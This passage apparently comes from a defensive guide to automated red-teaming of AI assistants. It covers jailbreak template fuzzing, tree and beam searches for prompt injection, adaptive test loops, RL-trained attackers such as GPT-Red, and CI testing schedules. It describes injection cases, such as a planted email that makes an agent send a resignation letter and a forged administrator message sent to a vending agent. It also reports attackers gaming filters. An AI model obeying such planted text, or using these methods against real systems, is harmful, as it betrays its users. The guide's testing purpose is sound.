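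They compared the rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, using 100 harmful questions and 50,000 queries. The middle column below gives the share of questions on which the best single template jailbroke the model, and the last column gives the share on which at least one of the best five did.

| Seed selection | Best template | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates, no fuzzing | 20% | 47% |
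| Each seed in turn | 29% | 59% |
| Random | 37% | 55% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% |

These success rates are out of date because the model is three years old, but the comparison between selection rules is still useful. Most of the gain came from simply using past rewards. MCTS-Explore beat UCB by only five or six questions, which could be luck, since each rule has a single result. Using several rewriting operators also helped. With only one, the fuzzer's best template jailbroke the model on 23% to 47% of the questions, depending on the operator, and crossover did best.

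Old attacks that no longer work can still be good seeds. The hand-written templates had failed on 46 of the 100 questions. GPTFuzzer found working attacks for 21 of them when it started only from templates that had never worked on this model, with up to 500 queries per question. When it started from the five best templates, it found attacks for all 46, averaging about 22 queries each. This is a reason for developers to keep attacks in the corpus after fixing the flaws they exploited.

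The method is less effective at finding new techniques. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the new templates often share expressions and structure with the old ones. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same selection rule to fuzz chat templates, the formatting that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It also tries to keep the model accurate on ordinary questions, so that the search does not favor changes that merely break the model.

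### How TurboFuzzLLM saves queries

GPTFuzzer tries every new template on every request, even if the template keeps failing. With 200 requests, a budget of 4,000 queries covers only 20 templates. Many of the templates also work on the same easy requests. Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *TURBOFUZZLLM* how they dealt with these problems at Amazon.

Their fuzzer tries the requests in random order and abandons a template once it has failed on 10% of them. It can still try that template on the skipped requests later, because one mutation operator leaves a template unchanged. Once any template succeeds on a request, the fuzzer removes that request from the list and uses its remaining queries on the others.

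TurboFuzzLLM also learns which operators to use. For each original template, it keeps a running score for each operator on that template's descendants. At first it picks operators at random, and later it favours those with high scores, though it still picks at random at least a fifth of the time. It also adds five new operators to the original ones. Two add fixed wording meant to make refusals less likely, one adds material at the end, and two show the rewriting model examples of successful templates. For instance, they may show it an original template next to a successful descendant and have it make the same kind of change to a different template.

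Goel and colleagues compared the two fuzzers on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with 4,000 queries per model. They also gave GPTFuzzer some of the improvements, including the removal of requests once an attack had succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

| Model | GPTFuzzer ASR | TurboFuzzLLM ASR | GPTFuzzer queries per success | TurboFuzzLLM queries per success |
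|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 98% | 73.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 34% | 100% | 60.3 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 100% | 34.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 100% | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 36% | 100% | 57.1 | 10.2 |

The paper's headline figure of about 20 queries per success is for GPT-4o, and the other models took fewer. None of the six models is current. The figure excludes calls to the rewriting model and the judge, and because it is an average, it doesn't show how many queries the hardest requests took. With a larger budget, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on all 200 requests against GPT-4o, averaging 29.3 queries each, or about 5,860 in total. If the two runs are comparable, the last four requests took around 470 queries each.

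Giving up early contributed most to the success rate on GPT-4o, which fell from 98% to 31% without it. The rate fell to 61% without the operator that copies a successful change, and to 76% without the learned selection rules.

Dropping broken requests makes the judge's false alarms more harmful. If the judge wrongly flags an answer, the fuzzer counts the request as broken and never tries it again, so a real weakness may go unnoticed. The judge in these tests was HarmBench's trained classifier, and Gao's figures for a HarmBench classifier suggest that some of the counted successes were false alarms. A second oracle therefore has to confirm each success before the fuzzer removes the request.

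### Searching with a tree of attempts

Template fuzzers look for text that works on many requests. Other methods work on one request at a time, using an attacker model that reads the assistant's reply and revises its attack. A single chain of revisions can easily get stuck. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, therefore let the chain branch:

1. For each surviving attempt, the attacker model reads the history and writes four new versions.
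2. An evaluator model removes versions that no longer ask for the same thing.
3. The assistant answers the remaining versions, and the evaluator rates each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. The program keeps the ten attempts with the highest ratings and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

In the bookshop, the attacker model might drift into asking for a novel's opening chapter. The assistant would answer, but the answer would reveal nothing about the ending. Removing such versions beforehand saves queries and keeps them from taking the place of better attempts when the program cuts the list to ten. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes the procedure as a beam search over prompts, which carries a fixed number of the best candidates from each round to the next.

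Mehrotra and colleagues measured what each part contributed, using 50 harmful requests to GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of them with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though the researchers reran it enough times to use more queries than the full method. Without removing off-topic versions, it succeeded on 72% and needed an average of 55.4 queries.

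The choice of evaluator mattered even more. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-4 in that role, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker model repeatedly marked failed attacks as successful, so the search stopped after about four queries. GPT-4 checked the final results and rejected most of these false positives, so the evaluator's errors made the assistant look safer.

### Searching with output probabilities

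A tester who can see the probability a model gives to each possible next token, or piece of text, can work out how close a failed attack came to causing a forbidden tool call. Shi and colleagues use two attacks that rely on these probabilities in their tests for indirect prompt injection.

In the actor-critic attack, a model called the actor writes a message to plant. The program measures how likely the forbidden call has become, and a second model, the critic, suggests how to improve the message. The actor revises it, and the cycle repeats.

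One beam search attack needs no model to write it. The search starts with a plain request for the forbidden function call and adds random tokens to the end. It keeps the tokens if they make the call more likely and removes them otherwise. It works on several candidates at once and drops those with low scores. The finished message ends in gibberish, so it can reveal a weakness in the model but doesn't show what a human attacker would probably write.

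### Why a yes or no makes search hard

Each planted message either steals Nora's booking code or fails. If 50 messages all fail, they all score 0, and the search has no basis for choosing among them. A fuzzer has the same problem when it must guess all three characters of "HI!" at once.

A search can find a successful attack in far fewer tries if it scores partial success. Suppose a message has to get three things right to succeed, and a random rewrite gets each of them right one time in 20. Getting all three right at once takes 8,000 tries on average, while a search that detects each correct part and keeps it takes about 60.

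For a jailbreak, many different answers count as a success, and a model can often rate how close an answer came. Shi and colleagues tried such ratings for prompt injection, but the rating model had difficulty ranking the responses. In their version of the tree search, they instead used edit distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the response into the forbidden call. If the real booking code is K7Q2 and the assistant sends the attacker CODE instead, the distance is 4. An ordinary summary of Nora's mail might be hundreds of characters away.

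However, a small distance does not guarantee progress. The Gemini model often copied a placeholder into the email where the private data should have gone, and the researchers could not tell whether messages that led to this were worth developing.

Probabilities can mislead a search too. Shi and colleagues' actor-critic score averages over all the tokens in the forbidden call, so it can be high even when one necessary token is very unlikely. Suppose the call has 20 tokens. The first, which starts the call, has a probability of 0.1%, and each of the others has a probability of 99% once the call has begun. The average (a geometric mean, since the score uses logarithms) is about 70%, yet the model would make the call less than once in 1,000 runs. The score also drops when the call varies in ways that would not stop the theft, such as using different quotation marks.

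Some evidence suggests that a yes-or-no verdict is sometimes enough to guide the search. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the 1-to-10 ratings with yes or no, the tree search succeeded on 86% of requests instead of 84%, a difference of one request. The attacker model could still read the assistant's full replies, which probably helped it more than the ratings did. The requests were also jailbreaks, which are easier to satisfy than a demand for one exact tool call. GPTFuzzer averages yes-or-no verdicts over many requests to get a graded score, but the score only helps once a template has worked on at least one request.

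For the mail assistant, the tester can use the log of tool calls to give partial credit: one point if the assistant calls the send tool, another if the recipient is the attacker and a third if the message contains the code. These points should be used only to guide the search, and the reported success rate should count only completed thefts.

### Using earlier results to choose the next test

In all these methods, the tester decides beforehand which failure to look for. CART, which Zhang and colleagues presented in September 2026, decides this during testing. One model writes a test, the target responds, and a judge's verdict helps determine what to test next.

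CART first tests each of its 12 risk categories once. After that it mostly uses Thompson sampling, a method that favours categories with many failures without neglecting those it has barely tested. For a category with f failures in n tests, it draws a random number from this distribution:

```
θ ~ Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)
```

CART then tests the category with the highest draw. If the assistant has failed f of n tests in a category, that category's average draw is (f + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the assistant has failed 5 of 10 tests for hallucination, 2 of 20 for prompt injection, and 0 of 2 for over-refusal. The average draws are then 50%, 14% and 25%. CART will usually test hallucination, but it will sometimes test over-refusal, whose draws vary widely because two tests are too few to rule out a problem.

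Without limits, such a system would soon keep repeating whatever worked last. CART therefore shows the test writer short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest risk scores, and requires it to change something substantial, such as the language, the setting or the user's role. About one in four tests is also based on a case from an existing benchmark, if a suitable one is available.

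In one run of 99 tests, the initial sweep of 12 revealed no failures. In the thirteenth test, the model failed by accepting a false statement and building on it. Of the 87 tests after the sweep, 58 were in the two weakest categories.

### How CART compares with replaying fixed tests

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with static replay, which sent unchanged benchmark prompts to the same models. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote CART's tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the results of both methods. CART found a higher failure rate than replay for every model tested with both. The gap was widest in tests of tool use, where replay found almost no failures.

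A separate experiment with Kimi K2.6 as the target tested all 49 combinations of seven models as writer and judge. CART's failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77%, so even the lowest was above replay's 5.5% with the strictest judge.

This is good evidence that a model can pass a fixed test and still have weaknesses close to it. It is weaker evidence that CART found those weaknesses by learning from earlier results, because CART also had a strong model write new tests, and those tests covered kinds of failure that many of the benchmark prompts were not designed to find. The study has no comparison in which the same model wrote new tests without seeing the results, so the effect of feedback is unknown. Each of the 49 combinations also had only one run, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

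The choice of writer affected the results much more than the choice of judge. Averaged over all seven judges, tests written by GPT-5.5 produced failures 57.8% of the time. Grok 4.3 came next with 25.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was last with 12.7%. Averaged over the writers, failure rates ranged from 17.3% to 28.5% depending on the judge. The researchers calculated that the writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation and the judge for 5.6%, with the rest depending on the particular pairing of writer and judge. About three-quarters of the writers' share came from GPT-5.5, so the other six models differed much less as writers.

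Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best model for writing tests is not necessarily the best judge. This is sensible, but their data cannot show which model judges best. A judge that reports more failures may be catching more real ones or marking acceptable answers as failures, and the researchers had other models review the verdicts of only one judge, Kimi K2.6. A developer can choose a test writer by counting the confirmed failures it finds, but needs answers labelled by people to choose a judge.

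### Choosing a method

The right method depends first on what the tester wants to find out.

| Purpose | Method | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find an attack for one particular request | Tree of attempts | The assistant's replies, with a rating or a yes or no |
| Find wording that works on many requests | Template fuzzing | A yes or no for each answer |
| Test the model against an attacker with unusual access | Actor-critic or beam search | Output probabilities |
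| Find out which kinds of failure are most common in testing | A closed loop such as CART | A verdict on each test |
| Compare two versions of the assistant | Replay of a static attack set | A yes or no for each answer |

Replay belongs on the list because an adaptive method gives each version different tests. If CART finds failures in 20% of its tests of one version and 15% of its tests of the next, the assistant may have improved, or the search may have tried less effective attacks.

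A company that trains its own model can read the output probabilities, but the bookshop rents its model and may see only the answers. Even a developer with full access should run at least one method against the finished product, because the probabilities come from the model alone. A search that relies on them may produce messages that a filter would block, or miss a weakness in how the tools handle a reply.

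The query budget rules out some methods. A template fuzzer with good seeds, or a tree search for a single jailbreak, may need only a few dozen queries per success on a weakly defended model. Finding a planted message that must work in many strangers' mailboxes takes far more. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues' tree search used between 1,080 and 4,860 queries to find its best message for each scenario, and beam search used at least 12,519. For a developer who wants thousands of varied attacks to train on, having a model rewrite a few successful ones in new styles takes less compute than searching for each from scratch.

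Relying on one method is also risky. In one of the email scenarios in those tests, beam search stole a password reset token 86% of the time and tree search only 12%. In a calendar scenario, tree search succeeded almost every time and beam search 10% of the time. A developer with enough budget should therefore split it between two methods that work differently.

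## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In a tree search, the attacker model reads its earlier attempts at a request, but its weights stay the same, so it starts the next request no better prepared. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and a developer can use it to train a model that attacks well in general, including in situations it has not encountered before.

### How a model learns to attack

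For the mail assistant, one round of training might go like this:

1. The program gives the attacker model a goal, such as obtaining Nora's booking code, and the model writes a group of eight messages.
2. Each message goes into a fresh copy of the mailbox, and the assistant carries out Nora's request.
3. The oracle gives a run a reward of 1 if the code reached the attacker's address and 0 if it did not.
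4. The program adjusts the attacker's weights so that messages like the successful ones become more likely and messages like the failed ones less likely.

Training repeats this many times with different goals and mailboxes. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, describe a common way of doing the fourth step, called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each message with the rest of its group:

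```
advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation
```

If two of the eight messages work, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. The size of the advantage determines how strongly the program adjusts the weights to make that message more or less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the round provides no training signal. If one message in a hundred works against the assistant, all eight would fail in about 92% of groups.

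Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. After standard GRPO training, the attacker's messages worked 5% of the time, averaged over 13 benchmarks. They then rewarded the attacker for varying its word choice whenever that variety fell too low, and gave rare successes extra weight. Together these changes raised the attack success rate (ASR) for a single message to 87%, although the attacker had trained on only 100 examples from one of the benchmarks. The tree search described earlier reached 11% on the same target and needed a new search for each example.

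### The attacker for the Atlas browser

Attacks on an agent can take many steps. The assistant may have to open a message, look something up, fill in a form and press a button before anyone can tell whether the attack worked. Reinforcement learning can still train the attacker in such cases because it needs only a reward for the whole run, so the tester doesn't have to know which step mattered.

OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for using reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which the assistant can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives two more reasons. The attacker is itself a leading language model, so it improves as those models improve, and the method can use very large amounts of computing.

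A late yes or no still gives the attacker little information, so it can test its ideas first. While reasoning about an attack, it sends a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond to the text. The simulator returns all the agent's actions and its full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. The attacker might learn, for instance, that the agent considered obeying the planted text but then noticed that the sender was a stranger. It can revise and retest the draft as often as it needs before choosing a final version.

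In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The company reports that its attacker could direct harmful tasks over tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the browser's model on such attacks. The post does not report how often the attacks succeeded.

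### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Reinforcement learning makes an attacker more likely to repeat whatever worked. Suppose the bookshop trains an attacker to make its assistant reveal endings, and the librarian's quiz is the first trick that succeeds. The attacker will write more quizzes, and each success will make further quizzes more likely. Soon it will write almost nothing else and miss approaches that might have revealed a second weakness. Yin and colleagues note that the problem is worst when successes are rare, because the attacker then has only a few examples to copy.

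Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to reward variety directly. They first had a language model write a long list of goals, each with its own test of success. One goal was to make the assistant urge the user to exercise daily, and its test was a yes-or-no question about whether the answer did so. An attacker that must meet thousands of different goals cannot succeed with one fixed message.

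It can still use the same trick for every goal, however. The researchers therefore had the attacker write several attacks in a row for each goal, and rewarded each later attack for differing from the earlier ones:

```
variety = 1 − greatest similarity to any earlier attack in the series
```

To measure similarity, the program turns each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A quiz about the ending of *Emma* and a quiz about the ending of *Dracula* would have quite different embeddings, although they use the same trick. So before comparing two attacks, the program removes the part of the embedding that reflects the goal. The rest mostly reflects style, so the two quizzes are then rated as similar.

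The full reward multiplies its parts:

```
reward = success × closeness to a sample attack × variety × brevity
```

The sample attack is a simple, usually ineffective one written for that goal. Closeness to it affects the score only for the first attack in a series, and variety only for the later ones. Rewarding brevity stops the attacker from padding its messages with random text to make them look different. Because the parts of the score are multiplied together, the attacker cannot make up for neglecting one by excelling at another. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety gets 0.09 overall, while one that scores 0.5 for each gets 0.25. Averaging the two scores would give both attacks 0.5.

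These are each method's averages over three training runs in tests of jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. Higher variety scores mean the attacks differed more from each other.

| Method | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier method that penalises repetition | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
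| Separate goals and tests | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attacks in a row | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarding variety of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

An attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost always succeeded, but its messages were nearly identical. The full method produced attacks that varied far more in style, with a success rate 17 percentage points lower.

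The success rates in the table come from a general filter for unsafe content, which doesn't test whether an answer meets the attack's specific goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked the answers against those goals, the two methods that make several attacks in a row succeeded only 3% of the time. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the filter and ignore the goal. This did not happen with indirect prompt injection, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success. There the full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained model. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

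Measuring variety remains difficult. The earlier method that penalises repetition scored better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but its attacks still looked much alike to the researchers. Rewarding varied wording, as Yin and colleagues do, has a similar drawback. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that their attacker still reused a few strategies, and that training a model on the repeated successes did not make it more robust. Developers should therefore count how many distinct techniques succeed, as well as the total number of successes.

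### How GPT-Red trains against its targets

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, gets much of its variety from its opponents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes its training as self-play, in which an attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its opponents, called defenders, were earlier OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5.

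Each round has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, such as searching the web or fixing some code, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It chooses one place where the attacker may write, usually a single tool response, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to post a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The program discards the trial runs.
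4. Code and language models check that the attack stays within the rules, for example by fitting the format of the tool response. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The program works out both rewards.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

GPT-Red normally receives the user's latest message and the original text it may alter. After a trial, it sometimes also receives a record of everything the defender did, along with the probabilities of the defender's tokens. It cannot change privileged files, such as the file containing a user's standing instructions for a coding agent.

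The attacker's reward depends on the kind of attack. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as a system prompt that forbids revealing a PIN, by writing a message in the conversation itself.

| Attack | What earns the attacker its reward | What earns the defender its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A valid attack achieves its goal | Ignoring the planted instructions and completing the user's task |
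| Direct prompt injection | The defender breaks a higher-ranking instruction | Following all the higher-ranking instructions |
| Jailbreak | An answer close to the most harmful one possible | A refusal or a safe answer, whichever fits the request |

In the first row, the attacker and the defender can both lose. A defender that stops work as soon as it sees a suspicious message also earns no reward, which discourages defenders from learning to avoid attacks by doing nothing.

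The attackers also exposed mistakes in the oracles. In one test, the system prompt banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. An attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grading code counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases.

GPT-Red can also write programs to test its drafts. One defender was instructed to report the first European car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote five versions of a message in which Audi came first and BMW second, with labels suggesting that only the second part counted. It ran each version five times. Four versions produced the wrong answer, BMW, every time, and the fifth produced it once. GPT-Red then submitted one of the reliable versions.

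When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths forced the attacker to look for each one's weakness. In an early run against nine defenders with fixed weights, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

Smaller experiments on direct prompt injection suggest that it helps to train the attacker and defender together. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, and rose again when the attacker found a new one. Defenders became more robust, and improved faster, when the attacker was also learning than when its weights were fixed, even if the fixed attacker could test its drafts. Attackers trained against a fixed model did well mainly against that model.

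OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest documented safety training run.

### What GPT-Red achieved

OpenAI tested GPT-Red by having it attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection. These scenarios were different from the ones GPT-Red had trained on. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

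A second trial tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by the company Andon Labs, talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. It added false details to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The trial shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live product, though few outsiders would have a simulation that resembled the target so closely.

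In the third trial, GPT-Red tried to extract private data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in ten new scenarios. The agent ran on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI also gave an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same tools and ran each attacker three times. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. A developer looking for simple weaknesses may therefore do about as well with a good general model and a way to test draft attacks as with a specially trained attacker.

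### Whether the comparison with people is fair

The human results come from the competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran and described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

The figure of 13% does not match either of the main measures in their report. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Even the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). So unless OpenAI used a different selection of scenarios, 13% cannot be the share in which at least one person broke GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues refer to an average success rate, which suggests that the figure describes a typical human attack. If so, they compared GPT-Red with an average contestant, and the best contestants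 together would have done considerably better.

The conditions also differed in several ways:

- **Effort.** Contestants chose freely among models with disguised names. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main rounds and received fewer attempts than any other model. GPT-Red could concentrate on it.
- **Feedback.** Contestants could see the agent's replies before submitting an attack, so they too could revise. But they worked by hand through a web page, while GPT-Red could write programs that ran many trials at once.
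- **Concealment.** In most scenarios a human attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-Red had to meet the same condition.
- **The target's settings.** The competition ran GPT-5.1 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and OpenAI used its own copy of the test environment.

In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from being able to test drafts quickly, and the rest from its training.

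Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not generate. The scenarios in this test were already written, so the comparison is good evidence that a trained attacker can search a known scenario more thoroughly than most people would, but a developer still needs people to decide which scenarios to test.

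### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 and then measured how well the new model resisted several kinds of attack.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Hardest direct-injection benchmark | Six times fewer failures than OpenAI's best production model of four months earlier |
| GPT-Red's direct injections in new environments | Failed on 0.05% of attempts |
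| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Competition scenarios, attacked again by GPT-Red | ASR below 4% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and one whole domain kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Human attacks from the competition | Resisted all of them |

These are large improvements, but the failure rate depends heavily on the test. Even among direct injections, it ranges from 0.05% to 4.1%. The lowest figure is for an attacker whose earlier attacks were used to train the model. The fifth row is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also held out agentic coding entirely. On the hardest of these tests, nearly half of the attacks worked. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself would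 be a more demanding test, but OpenAI reports no such result.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gain is due to GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways, and OpenAI had already been training models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. The smaller self-play experiments do suggest that the attacks helped. OpenAI also says that the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that it did not simply refuse more often, but gives no figures for either claim.

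Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is "far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on attacks in images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks. In its training for indirect injection, the attacker could alter only one tool response or a limited set of files, so the results are little evidence of how a model would fare against someone who controls several sources at once, such as a web page and an email that support each other.

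### Why OpenAI keeps the attacker internal

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red and keeps it separate from the models it deploys, so that the deployed models learn to resist its attacks without learning to write them. Beutel and colleagues had to train their attacker from a model without safety training, because a safety-trained model might have refused to attack.

Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks from the competition that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of them succeeded on each model. None of the attacks collected against the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker trained against the strongest models could therefore be dangerous to many other companies' products, so its developer should restrict access to its successful attacks as well as its weights.

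Because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red secret, outsiders cannot repeat its tests or use GPT-Red on their own assistants. However, only the strongest version of the method is secret. Yin and colleagues have published code that trains a small open model as the attacker. After training on a wider range of tasks, that attacker succeeded on 52% of single attempts against an agent running GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model with defences against prompt injection. Companies and criminals without OpenAI's resources can therefore train their own attackers.

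## Which tests run at which stage of development

A tree search can need thousands of queries for a single scenario, and training an attacker takes far more computing. Developers cannot do either every time someone rewords a system prompt, so they have to run these slow tests rarely and use quicker ones for frequent checks. Software projects divide their fuzzing in the same way, and several studies have measured how much the short runs catch.

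### Ten minutes of fuzzing per code change

CIFuzz is the check that OSS-Fuzz offers for proposed code changes. It runs for ten minutes by default and starts from inputs saved from earlier fuzzing. If coverage data shows which of a project's fuzzers a change affects, CIFuzz runs only those. Otherwise, according to OSS-Fuzz, it divides the ten minutes among all of them.

Developers are willing to wait roughly ten minutes for test results, but researchers usually recommend running a fuzzer for at least 24 hours. In *Effectiveness and Scalability of Fuzzing Techniques in CI/CD Pipelines*, Klooster, Turkmen and colleagues (2022) tested shorter runs, from five minutes to eight hours, using three fuzzers together on nine open-source libraries with known bugs. In 15 minutes, the fuzzers detected at least one bug in about half of the libraries. For some libraries, they detected no more bugs in eight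 hours than in 15 minutes. In the library that gained most from extra time, running them 32 times as long only doubled the number of bugs triggered. The researchers recommend fuzzing each change for 15 minutes and occasionally running the fuzzers overnight for eight hours.

Wolff, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Fuzzing Left in Software Workflows*, asked 44 practitioners how long they would wait for fuzzing results. From the answers they derived limits of five minutes on a developer's own machine, an hour for an automatic check and 24 hours for a special audit. They then tried six fuzzers on ten real regressions. The fuzzers found about 50% of them within five minutes and 60% within an hour, and none found the other four in that time. OSS-Fuzz had already caught all ten, so fuzzers probably find a smaller share of regressions in general.

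The starting corpus made a large difference. The fuzzer AFL found a bug in the program HAProxy within five minutes in 95% of runs when it started from a well-developed corpus, but in none when it started from a fixed one.

Short fuzzing runs are worthwhile mainly because most new bugs come from recent changes (77%, according to a study by Zhu and Böhme cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*). Google's ClusterFuzzLite, a smaller relative of OSS-Fuzz that projects run themselves, therefore combines short and long runs. According to Google's *Running ClusterFuzzLite*, a ten-minute run on each code change stops at the first crash, while a longer run, ideally every day, reports all crashes, including old ones. The long run also builds the corpus of test inputs from which the short run starts.

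### A short check on every change

An assistant is much slower to test than an image viewer. Suppose one run of the mail assistant takes 30 seconds and the developer can do 20 runs at a time. Ten minutes then allows 400 runs, too few to search for new attacks in several scenarios, so the short check should replay attacks that have worked before. Running 40 of these attacks and 20 ordinary tasks five times each takes seven and a half minutes, which leaves a little time for reruns.

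Any change to the system prompt, a tool, a filter or a permission should trigger the tests. System prompt edits need testing even though they only change text. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery in one night by editing the prompt, and a careless edit could undo a defence just as quickly. Whoever made the change should deal with any failure, because they know what changed and can most easily reverse it.

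Some changes need no testing. Klooster and colleagues compared compiled fuzzing programs before and after each change and found that, on average, 55% were identical, so fuzzing them again would have been wasted effort. The mail assistant's developer can skip the check if a change, such as a new colour for the settings page, cannot affect the model's input or what its tools do. Editing a tool's description requires the full check even if the tool's code stays the same, because the description is part of the input the model uses to choose its actions.

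When a test fails, the developer should rerun it on the old and new versions. If the attack works about equally often on both, the change probably didn't cause the problem. The team still has to fix the problem, but doesn't have to delay the change.

A similar comparison can reveal faults that no test checks for. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, use one to find backdoors, which are hidden functions that give an attacker access to a program. Their tool, Lily, records which kinds of operating-system calls a program makes during a ten-minute fuzzing run. It raises an alarm only if the new version makes a combination of calls that it doesn't usually make and that the old version doesn't make on the same input. Lily detected backdoored code changes 90% of the time on average and raised false alarms for 0.2% of harmless changes. For whole releases, which bundle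 many changes, the false-alarm rate was 4.3%.

The mail assistant's developer could do the same with tool calls. If the new version sometimes sends a message when Nora asks only for a summary, and the old version never did, somebody should look at the run even if nothing leaked. This extension of Lily is untested, and an assistant's random variation would probably cause more false alarms.

CIFuzz's rule of ignoring crashes it cannot reproduce does not suit an assistant. An attack that works one time in ten would usually fail on a single rerun, so the rule would screen out a real weakness. The developer has to count how often the attack succeeds over several runs.

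### A longer search each night

In eight hours, the same equipment can do 19,200 runs. Running each of the 60 tests 50 times takes 3,000 of them and catches weaknesses that the short check misses. If an attack works one time in ten, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it, while 50 runs have about a 0.5% chance. The other 16,200 runs can be used to search for new attacks, divided between two methods such as template fuzzing and tree search.

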